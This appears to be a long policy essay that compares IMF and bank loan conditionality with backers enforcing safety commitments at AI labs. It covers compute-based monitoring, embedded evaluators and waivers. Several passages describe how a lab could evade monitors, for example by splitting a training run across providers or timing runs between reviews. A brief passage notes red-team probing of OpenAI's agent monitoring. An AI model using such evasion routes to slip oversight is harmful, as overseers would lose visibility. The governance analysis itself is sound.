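Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge in its AI principles not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs the merged lab, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. A backer that relies on a founder's convictions should allow for the chance that those convictions will change. Google DeepMind now has internal safety councils and a published safety framework, which Google can revise.

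### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to the effort, over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to products.

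The IMF evaluators' finding about economic teams and ministries applies well to OpenAI. Its leaders made the promise, but keeping it meant taking chips from people building and running products. Sutskever's team also lost influence within months, because he was one of the directors who had briefly removed Altman.

After several US senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024, Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. A company-wide share is easier to reach because OpenAI could relabel product work as safety work. OpenAI has not published accounts showing whether it met either version of the pledge. In February 2026 it disbanded another small team, which had explained the company's mission to its staff and the public.

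No payment depended on the safety team receiving its 20 percent. Suppose Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of compute, had made each new block of chips conditional on the team getting that share. Product managers, like Drazen's importers, would have lost more by refusing than by giving up some chips. If Microsoft had been willing to delay its partner's products, the condition would have helped Sutskever and Leike without changing anyone's opinion of their research.

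### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, so the company should be unusually likely to want safety measures already. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. According to TIME, Anthropic still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense to commit to such things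 alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic may have cared about safety as much in 2026 as in 2023, but the cost of pausing, c, had risen because its rivals were stronger and it had more revenue to lose. High ownership was therefore not enough to preserve the promise, and Anthropic could change the policy because it had written it. A condition that binds later leadership would be most useful in this situation. If a large investor had tied its next payment to the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have needed that investor's consent to change it or would have risked losing the money.

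It is less clear that this would have made anyone safer. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. Similarly, in the model by Jensen and colleagues, changes at one lab can push another to cut corners. A condition that holds a lab to its promises also prevents it from correcting bad ones. A backer could allow for this by letting the lab change the policy only after an outside review or several months' notice.

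### How labs score on their voluntary promises

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the companies began making to the White House in July 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and researching risks to society. Wang and colleagues turned them into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit only for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

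A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, so a company that scores zero on model weights may still have strong protection for them. A company may also score high because it writes good reports.

In a December 2025 paper, researchers at the safety organization SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice from every framework would have scored 52 percent. The scores measure the quality of the promises rather than compliance, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score 20 percent.

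The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked a panel of experts in December 2025 to grade eight companies on their overall safety practices. The panel used public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The grades depend on the panel's judgment, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact marks.

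None of these studies shows how a lab would behave if it could lose money or compute. A company that scored 50 percent without that risk might score 90 percent if $10 billion depended on it, or it might only improve its paperwork. Companies that broke these promises did still risk bad publicity and perhaps stricter laws.

But the scores do give a rough idea of what labs do when no backer is threatening to withhold anything, which is close to what Konstantinidis and Reinsberg had to estimate for governments. A backer could use the scores as a starting point for each measure it is considering. If a lab already publishes thorough test results, paying it to continue will change little, except perhaps to keep later leaders from stopping. If a lab discloses almost nothing about the security of its model weights, the backer should first find out whether the security is poor or merely secret. If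 it is poor, the lab probably finds the work expensive or doesn't much want to do it, and the backer will need a larger penalty to get it done.

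## Monitoring: what a backer can see

A backer needs reliable information to tell whether a lab's security is poor or merely secret. The chance that the backer sees a breach, d in the formula for when a lab complies, depends on who supplies the evidence, how soon it arrives and whether anyone can check it. Lenders to governments have relied heavily on borrowers' own reports, which has sometimes gone badly wrong.

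### How the IMF checks a borrower

The IMF and the borrower agree beforehand on a technical memorandum that defines items such as foreign reserves and sets out which data the government must send and by when. If the data are too uncertain for a firm condition, the IMF may set an indicative target, which it tracks but which the borrower can miss without needing a waiver. It can turn the target into a performance criterion once the uncertainty falls. A backer could do the same with a new safety measurement, such as how often a lab's monitoring catches an AI agent breaking its rules. The IMF also publishes the conditions of its programs in a database called MONA, so outsiders can follow them.

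The IMF can check prior actions before it pays, but otherwise it depends mostly on the government's reports, and it cannot search a finance ministry. It therefore penalizes false reports. If it discovers within four years that it paid based on wrong information, its Board can either excuse the breach or ask for repayment, normally within 30 days. In 2000, after several governments, including Ukraine's, had given it misleading figures, the IMF also began examining the controls at borrowers' central banks. It expects those banks to publish independently audited accounts.

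### Mozambique's hidden loans

In 2013 and 2014, two state-owned companies in Mozambique, Proindicus and MAM, borrowed about $1.16 billion from foreign banks for coastal security and shipyards. The government guaranteed the loans without telling parliament or the IMF, although its IMF program limited this kind of borrowing. The IMF kept holding its reviews, and in December 2015 it approved a new loan of about $283 million without knowing about the debts.

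The Wall Street Journal reported on the Proindicus loan in April 2016. The IMF called off a staff visit and suspended its payments to Mozambique, whose government then admitted that it had not disclosed more than $1 billion of debt. Other donors also suspended aid. The IMF pressed for an independent audit, which the investigations firm Kroll carried out. Kroll's 2017 summary, which also covered a third company, left about $500 million of spending unexplained. The IMF made emergency loans to the country in 2019 and 2020 but did not approve another regular program until May 2022.

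The penalty was severe, but it came about three years after the first loan. Manuel Chang, the finance minister at the time of the loans, had signed the guarantees himself, so the ministry that reported to the IMF had a reason to hide them. A US jury convicted him of fraud and money-laundering conspiracies in 2024. The banks that made the loans had known about them all along. A backer that relies on a lab's own reports takes a similar risk. It would be safer with a second source that the lab does not control, such as a compute provider's billing records.

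### Why company loans are easier to check

Suppose a bank lends to a company on condition that its debts stay below four times its annual earnings. Every quarter the company sends the bank its accounts and a certificate, signed by a finance officer, stating that it meets the condition. The bank checks this by dividing the debts by the earnings. An outside auditor checks the accounts once a year. The company often needs this audit for its shareholders anyway, so it costs the bank very little. A false certificate normally counts as a default, and knowingly lying to a bank to get a loan is a crime in the United States.

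Companies can still manipulate the figures they report. A 1994 study by Mark DeFond and James Jiambalvo of 94 companies that had broken covenants found signs that they had inflated their earnings in the year before the breach. Audits can also fail. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, even though auditors had approved its financial statements for years.

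A bank monitoring a loan can rely on accountants, who share rules about what counts as a debt, and on records the borrower already keeps for its taxes. No comparable rules define an adequate test for dangerous abilities, and a lab doesn't need such a test to file its taxes. A backer that wants to check a safety condition may have to pay experts to both design and carry out the check.

### What a compute provider can observe

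A compute provider already has some of the evidence needed to check whether a lab is honoring a safety condition. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers help governments regulate AI by acting as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A provider could use the same abilities to check a safety condition in its own contract, or to help another backer check one.

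As a securer, the provider guards the buildings and the network. Heim and colleagues judged that good providers and careful customers could together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a government's hackers. The lab decides which of its employees can open its files, so the provider alone can't vouch for the security of the model's weights.

Providers already keep extensive records to bill customers and maintain machines. They would verify what a lab has told them by comparing it with these records. To enforce a condition, they can easily suspend the lab's account or reduce its number of chips. In 2024, however, they could not block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data, so a provider worried about one model might have to restrict the lab's other work too.

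| Data | What the data can show | Does the provider have it? | Can the lab disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | The most compute the lab could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes | Yes, but the work would probably run slower |
| Activity of individual chips | A closer estimate of the compute used | Some providers do | Yes, but the work would probably run slower |
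| Code, training data and settings | What the lab trained and which tests it ran | Normally no | The provider normally cannot look |

Suppose a lab has promised its provider not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, unless outside testers are ready to examine it. The provider starts with the bill:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed used × time

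If the lab rents 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed for 60 days, it performs about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit. If the lab rented only 10,000 chips for the same period, the provider could rule out a breach on its own machines from the bill alone, because even at top speed those chips would perform only about half of 10²⁶ operations.

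The 50,000 chips might have been training several small models or answering customers' questions, which is called inference. To find out, the provider looks at how the machines behaved. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Inference involves constant communication with customers. The provider could also ask the lab to declare what it is running, compare the declaration with the data and investigate any mismatch.

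Researchers tested software that sorts computing jobs in this way on more than 3,000 AI jobs, and it told ten model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that the jobs were more uniform than those in a commercial data center, and that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which break a condition, and its software correctly classifies 95 percent of both the jobs that comply and those that don't. It would catch nine or ten of the breaches but also raise about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong. An alarm could justify asking a lab questions, but not cutting it off.

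Training has also changed since 2024. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so part of a training run may look like ordinary use of a finished model.

### Knowing who the customer is

Usage records help only if the provider knows whose they are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) found that US law did not require cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. It proposed a rule modeled on banking, under which providers would identify any customer whose use passed a set amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

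Egan and Heim thought overseeing rented compute had an advantage over controlling chip sales, because a provider can stop renting at any time but a seller can't take back an exported chip. They also wanted providers to share information, so that a customer could not stay under the threshold by splitting its work among them. Competition law might discourage rival companies from doing this, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

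The US government adopted part of the idea in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation also ended the order's separate requirement that American labs report their own large training runs. A January 2021 order still directed the department to write customer identification rules, but the department had not produced a final one.

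A provider can put the same requirement in its contract without waiting for a law. Amazon already knows who Anthropic is, but a lab could also rent chips through a subsidiary or a reseller, so a useful clause would require the lab to name every company that obtains compute for it.

### What stays out of sight

Even a provider with perfect usage records would not know what a lab was trying to do. The lab could use the same chips at the same speed to make a model better at hacking or to train it to refuse requests for help with hacking. The provider also couldn't use the records to decide which experiments count as safety research.

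The quality of a safety test is equally hard to see. Testing uses far less compute than training, so both a thorough test and a careless one might go unnoticed among the lab's other jobs. Heim and colleagues found that a provider could not confirm whether a lab had run a particular test without access to its code or data. They suggested confidential computing, which uses a protected area on some chips, including Nvidia's H100, to certify facts about a job without revealing the rest of it. A lab might use it to prove that a particular model took a particular test and what it scored. In 2024 nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use, and a backer could not learn from them whether the test was difficult enough.

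A lab can also move work elsewhere. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and each sees only the work on its own machines. A lab with a limit of 10²⁶ operations could do half of a larger training run at one provider, copy the partly trained model to another and finish it there. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers watch the rate of use as well as the total. Each provider would at least notice that the lab had enough chips to pass the limit, even if the total on its own machines stayed below it. Providers can monitor chips that the lab owns and runs itself only if the lab lets them.

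Recent technical proposals solve parts of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a data center's traffic in a form both sides could later trust. The device would cover only machines that the lab has declared, so finding undeclared ones would require other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify international agreements through control of chips, but considers only their technical feasibility. A backer would also need the lab's permission to inspect its sites, and other providers' permission to see their records.

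### Evaluators inside the lab

An evaluator who works inside the lab can see much of what a provider can't. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, piloted this kind of evaluation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

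METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the lab's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's time. The World Bank spent about two and a half times as much staff time supervising its average successful reform program.

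METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

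Readers could not check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the removed items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material.

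Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. A backer that required a minimum share of compute for safety would have wanted that check more than any other.

Still, METR learned things that the public could not. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought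 the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a payment had depended on that threshold, a backer that had read only the public report could easily have missed a possible breach.

Labs have begun to make such access more permanent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.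 OpenAI has allowed a shorter exercise, in which METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents. They found several, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified that.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined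 an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Anthropic could also review and edit the text of METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September (METR, 2026), although METR approved the final version. METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public, writing in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

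SE Gyges's point about authority is the most serious, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors the way Anthropic can end an evaluator's access. A backer could partly fix this with a contract that names the evaluator and treats a loss of access as a breach. Anthropic could still end the access, but it would risk the next payment. Such a contract would also make it harder for a lab to drop a check halfway through.

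### Shareholders, rivals and confidential data

Compute providers also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so reporting a breach could lower the value of their shares. Google and SpaceX also sell models that compete with Anthropic's. A competitor might exaggerate a breach, or use its monitoring to learn when the next model is coming. Heim and colleagues noted that US and British competition authorities were already examining the ties between providers and labs. Heim and colleagues expected oversight to have little effect on competition because it would apply to only a few very large customers, but those customers are the labs whose plans a rival would most like to know.

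Labs also have legitimate secrets. A provider normally promises not to look at customers' data without permission, unless it must do so to keep its machines working or comply with the law. Labs would be reluctant to rent from a provider that broke this promise. Even usage data that seem harmless can reveal something about a lab's work, so Heim and colleagues wanted the terms of service to state clearly what a provider collects, how it uses the data and how long it keeps them.

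An independent verifier could receive usage records from all of a lab's providers, compare them with the lab's declarations and tell the backer only whether the lab met the condition. Rivals would learn little, and no single provider could hide a breach to protect its shares in the lab. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. Having the backer choose and pay the verifier would also help, though a backer with shares in the lab might choose a lenient one.

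Another option is for a lab to report a few agreed numbers and keep everything else private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such measures: how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. Outside evaluators would monitor them. The lab would reveal much less than by opening its accounts and records, but a backer could rely on the compute figure only if an evaluator had completed the kind of check that Anthropic dropped in the autumn.

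A verifier that cannot publish its evidence should at least be able to tell the backer how much of it the lab withheld. METR's right to disclose redactions is a good model. A backer could also sign a confidentiality agreement to see the evidence itself, which works for a pension fund but not for a backer that builds competing models.

### How quickly a check must work

A check that is adequate this year may be too slow next year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause developing more powerful AI. One is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement at the start. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, it would catch up faster if it broke the agreement later.

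In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for breaking it undetected and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes its own development. Breaking the agreement stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. That chance depends on both the effort put into monitoring and the time available:

d = 1 − e^(−m × w)

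Here w is the number of months before the breach succeeds, and m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover it. An m of 0.1, for example, means about a one in ten chance of discovery each month.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up (w) | Monitoring rate needed (m) | Chance of detection if the rate stays at 0.032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 32% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 24% |
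| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 17% |

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, they would pay for a monitoring rate of at most about 0.056, which stops being enough after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so the direction of these results matters more than the exact times.

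Deterring a breach is also much easier than preventing one. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that broke the agreement anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring.

A backer that reviews a lab at fixed intervals can miss a forbidden training run if the lab's computing capacity is growing. Suppose the run would take six months on the lab's present chips, and the backer reviews the lab every six months. If the lab doubles its capacity, the run might take three months, and the lab could start it just after one review and finish before the next. Unannounced checks would make this riskier for the lab, and a compute provider's usage records could reveal the run within days.

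The backer then needs enough time to act. In Gan's model, detecting a breach and responding to it must together take less time than the breach needs to succeed. If a forbidden run took three months, SpaceX could notice it on the second day and still be unable to stop it, because its agreements with Anthropic have a 90-day notice period.

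## Waivers and renegotiation

A backer that learns of a breach can cut the lab off or do nothing, but it can also formally waive the condition, withhold part of the money, ask for something in return, or rewrite the agreement. Lenders to governments and companies take these intermediate steps much more often than they cancel a loan. Some of their waivers show that nobody took the condition seriously, but lenders also use waivers to fix contracts whose drafters didn't foresee what happened.

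### When the IMF may waive a condition

The IMF's Board may waive a missed performance criterion only if it concludes that the program will still succeed. The IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024) also requires that the miss be minor or temporary, or that the government have acted to correct it. Staff can call a miss minor if they decide that the criterion no longer matters, including when they designed it badly.

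The government asks for the waiver in its letter of intent, and staff recommend it on one of these grounds. They try to work out how much of the miss came from an outside shock, such as a drought, and how much came from the government's own choices. If the government had no good excuse, they may ask it to make up the shortfall immediately. The waiver is valid only if the government's data are accurate, so a government that understates a breach can lose the waiver.

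Another kind of waiver covers missing information. If a test date has passed but the figures are not yet available, the Board can still pay unless something clearly suggests a breach. A compute provider might need the same option if a lab's outside testers were a month late with their report.

A missed structural benchmark needs no waiver because it does not block payment by itself, and the IMF's Board can decide that progress elsewhere makes up for it. Ghana met four of the eleven benchmarks in the fifth review of its current loan and missed three, according to The Ghana Report's *IMF optimistic about Ghana's post-programme outlook, urges sustained fiscal discipline*. It completed three others late or as a prior action, and expected to complete the last by December 2025. The Board completed the review and released about $385 million, MyJoyOnline reported.

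The IMF can also pay in part. If it is considering two reviews together and the government met its targets at the first but missed them at the second, it can complete neither, or complete only the first and spread the remaining money over later reviews. If a large shock such as a pandemic explains most of the misses, it can complete both and pay in full. The IMF's main long-term loans to poor countries end if the government completes no review for 18 months, with a grace period of at most three months.

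Some waivers are avoidable. The IMF writes adjustors into its programs, which change a target automatically after a foreseeable event outside the government's control. If foreign grants arrive $50 million short, for example, the minimum level of reserves might fall by $50 million. An AI contract could similarly extend a testing deadline by one day for each day that the testers are late. The lab would then not need a waiver for a delay it didn't cause, so a waiver request would be stronger evidence of a problem at the lab itself.

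### How often governments miss their conditions

*Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs, 2018) provides the most detailed public record of what happened to individual conditions, covering 668 IMF programs from 1980 to 2009. The IMF waived about 5 percent of binding structural conditions, such as selling a state company, in the mid-1980s and about 30 percent by the mid-2000s. It waived less than about 5 percent of numerical targets on budgets, debt and money for most of the period.

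These figures understate the number of breaches. The Board approves almost every waiver staff request, but staff don't send the Board a review if the program has gone badly wrong. Reinsberg and colleagues therefore also counted interruptions, meaning reviews that the IMF completed more than 90 or 180 days late, depending on the type of loan, or never completed. By this measure, 62 percent of programs were interrupted, including 28 percent that later resumed and 34 percent that never did. Some delays had nothing to do with conditions, because a change of government or slow paperwork can also hold up a review.

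Interrupted programs had slightly more binding conditions than the others, but the clearer difference was in what the conditions required:

| Average number per program | Interrupted | Not interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| All binding conditions | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Structural conditions | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Prior actions | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Privatization conditions | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Public-sector reform conditions | 1.4 | 0.7 |

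The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. However, in statistical models that controlled for other factors, more conditions were associated with more temporary interruptions, but not more permanent ones.

Programs with more conditions also had a larger share of them waived, but the effect was small. A program with 42 extra conditions had a waived share about 2.4 percentage points higher, and 15 extra structural conditions raised the share by up to 2.7 points.

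Reinsberg and colleagues blame the way the IMF writes its programs. One department drafts the program, and several others can insist on additions. Each department wants credit for its own reform, and none bears the full consequences of overloading the government. Indonesia once had 117 conditions, and the IMF's historian, James Boughton, later said that "nobody expected Indonesia to fulfill all 117 of these promises". A government that expects waivers has little reason to argue over the list before it signs. An AI backer could make the same mistake if its lawyers, security staff and policy team each added a few demands to a contract and its managers later waived whatever the lab found hardest to meet.

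The link may also exist because the IMF sets more conditions for governments it distrusts, and those governments would miss more of them anyway. The IMF's *Review of the 2002 Conditionality Guidelines* (2005) found that staff tended to set more conditions for such governments in one of the IMF's two main kinds of program. Reinsberg and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by using the number of countries in IMF programs at the time, since the IMF sets more conditions when many countries want its money. The link held up, but their results suggest that the IMF also waives more at such times, whatever the number of conditions, so the test isn't very convincing. Mourmouras and colleagues, who studied fewer programs, had found that the number of conditions made no material difference.

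The researchers later extended their data to 763 programs up to 2015. *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, published in The Conversation, reports that the number of conditions again predicted interruptions. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* (2022), by Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, found that an interruption also undermined investors' confidence and raised the government's borrowing costs, so a government loses more than the IMF's own money. A lab whose backer publicly refused a waiver could likewise have to pay more to raise money from other backers.

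IMF waiver rates since 2009 aren't comparable with earlier ones, because structural reforms are no longer performance criteria and missing one no longer requires a waiver. Governments still request waivers of the remaining criteria, as they did in the IMF's *Ecuador* (2026), *Papua New Guinea* (2026) and *Togo* (2026) reports. Guinea-Bissau missed several numerical targets and still received $3.2 million, according to Channel Africa's *IMF completes two reviews of Guinea‑Bissau's reform programme, releases $3.2 million*.

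The IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026) combines Egypt's requests for a waiver, modified criteria and more time with a complaint that the government's sale of state assets had stalled. The Board released about $2.3 billion and extended the program to December 15, 2026, as reported in Ahram Online's *IMF approves $2.27 bln for Egypt, extends $8bn programme to end-2026* (2026). Egypt's inflation had fallen sharply and its reserves had risen, so the IMF could point to real progress, but it released the money without the deeper reform.

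The IMF finished a review of its lending conditions on September 14, 2026, covering programs from January 2018 to December 2024. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that repeated shocks and implementation failures had kept some countries from restoring their finances. The IMF plans to base programs on more realistic assumptions, avoid excessive conditions and assess each program more systematically when it ends. The plan fits the argument that overloaded programs fail, but the IMF had already told its staff in 2002 to use only essential conditions, and in 2005 it found that the number of structural conditions had hardly fallen.

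Most of the IMF's directors also supported making budget cuts earlier where feasible. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) criticized this as imposing large cuts all at once. If governments can't carry out the cuts, the IMF will probably receive more requests for waivers.

### Gentler treatment for allies

A lender may also forgive a breach because it favors the borrower. Christopher Kilby (2009), in *The Political Economy of Conditionality*, compared the World Bank's payments on adjustment loans with the borrowers' economic performance. He measured each government's friendliness with the United States by its votes in the United Nations. Payments depended on performance, but much less so for governments friendly with the United States. The Bank seems to have enforced its conditions selectively, which could explain why studies that combine all borrowers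 find so little enforcement.

Randall Stone (2004) found a similar pattern in the IMF's loans to African countries. After a program broke down, the IMF resumed lending sooner to countries with influential patrons such as the United States or France.

The evidence from waivers is weaker. In Reinsberg and colleagues' data, governments that voted with the G7, a group of large rich democracies, more often than average had 2.3 percentage points more of their conditions waived. This difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for other factors. Countries that received more foreign aid per person than average were about 19 percentage points less likely to have a program break down for good, but this simple comparison doesn't account for other factors that could explain the difference.

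Favored borrowers may not need waivers if they get easier conditions at the start. Governments that held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council when their program began had about eight fewer conditions. In a separate study of up to 314 IMF loans from 1992 to 2008, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2015) found that Security Council members had about 30 percent fewer conditions. Because these seats rotate, a country's membership is less likely than its voting record to reflect the state of its economy. A backer could similarly favor a lab by writing weak conditions instead of waiving strict ones.

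A lender can also enforce some conditions more firmly than others. Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026) records a discussion in which one participant complained that the IMF makes governments remove subsidies before it pays them, yet lets them miss minimum levels of social spending without consequence. Another participant, who had studied three years of programs, pointed out that most of these minimums are indicative targets, which governments can miss without needing a waiver. In effect, the IMF has decided in advance to be lenient about them.

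An AI investor could make its payments conditional on revenue targets and leave safety for discussion at the next review. Even if it sincerely promised to treat the two equally, only a missed revenue target would stop a payment.

### Banks renegotiate almost everything

Banks change their agreements with companies so often that a waiver is weak evidence that the company is in trouble. In *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi (2009) studied a large sample of loans to American listed companies and found that over 90 percent of the long-term loans were renegotiated before they were due. The two sides often made large changes to the amount, price or length of the loan, but rarely because the company was in distress or had defaulted. More often, they renegotiated because of new information about the company's prospects or because credit had become cheaper. Roberts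 (2015) later found that the typical bank loan was renegotiated about every nine months.

AI companies also renegotiate deals that nobody has breached, as SpaceX and Anthropic did in 2026. The parties to a long compute contract will probably renegotiate it several times, and each time the lab could ask to weaken a safety condition in exchange for a better price.

Breaches of bank covenants are common too. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi, 2012) examines the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, between 10 and 20 percent of the companies reported breaching a financial covenant. Most had not missed a payment, and lenders usually agreed to new terms rather than demanding immediate repayment in full.

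The breaches still led the companies to buy fewer businesses, spend less on equipment, reduce their debts and pay less to shareholders. They were also more likely to replace their chief executives. The new agreements often limited the companies' decisions more tightly. Operating results and share prices tended to improve afterwards.

A company that breaches a covenant is often doing badly, so it might have cut its spending anyway. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts, 2008) dealt with this by comparing companies just on either side of a covenant's limit. Suppose a loan requires a company to have a net worth of at least $100 million. A company with $99 million is in much the same condition as one with $101 million, but only the first has given its bank the right to intervene. Companies that breached cut their quarterly investment by about 1 percent of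 their capital, which was 13 percent of what they had been investing.

The cuts were concentrated in companies where lenders had more reason to distrust managers or had less information about them. This suggests that the lenders used their new power where they thought they needed it.

Lenders have since become less interested in such early warnings. Griffin, Nini and Smith found that the share of listed American companies reporting a covenant breach fell by about 70 percent between 1997 and 2019. They think lenders became more willing to miss some troubled borrowers to get fewer false alarms. A backer that sets safety conditions faces the same choice. A strict condition that a lab often breaches in small ways gives the backer regular chances to intervene, but also makes breaches feel normal.

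### What a waiver can cost the lab

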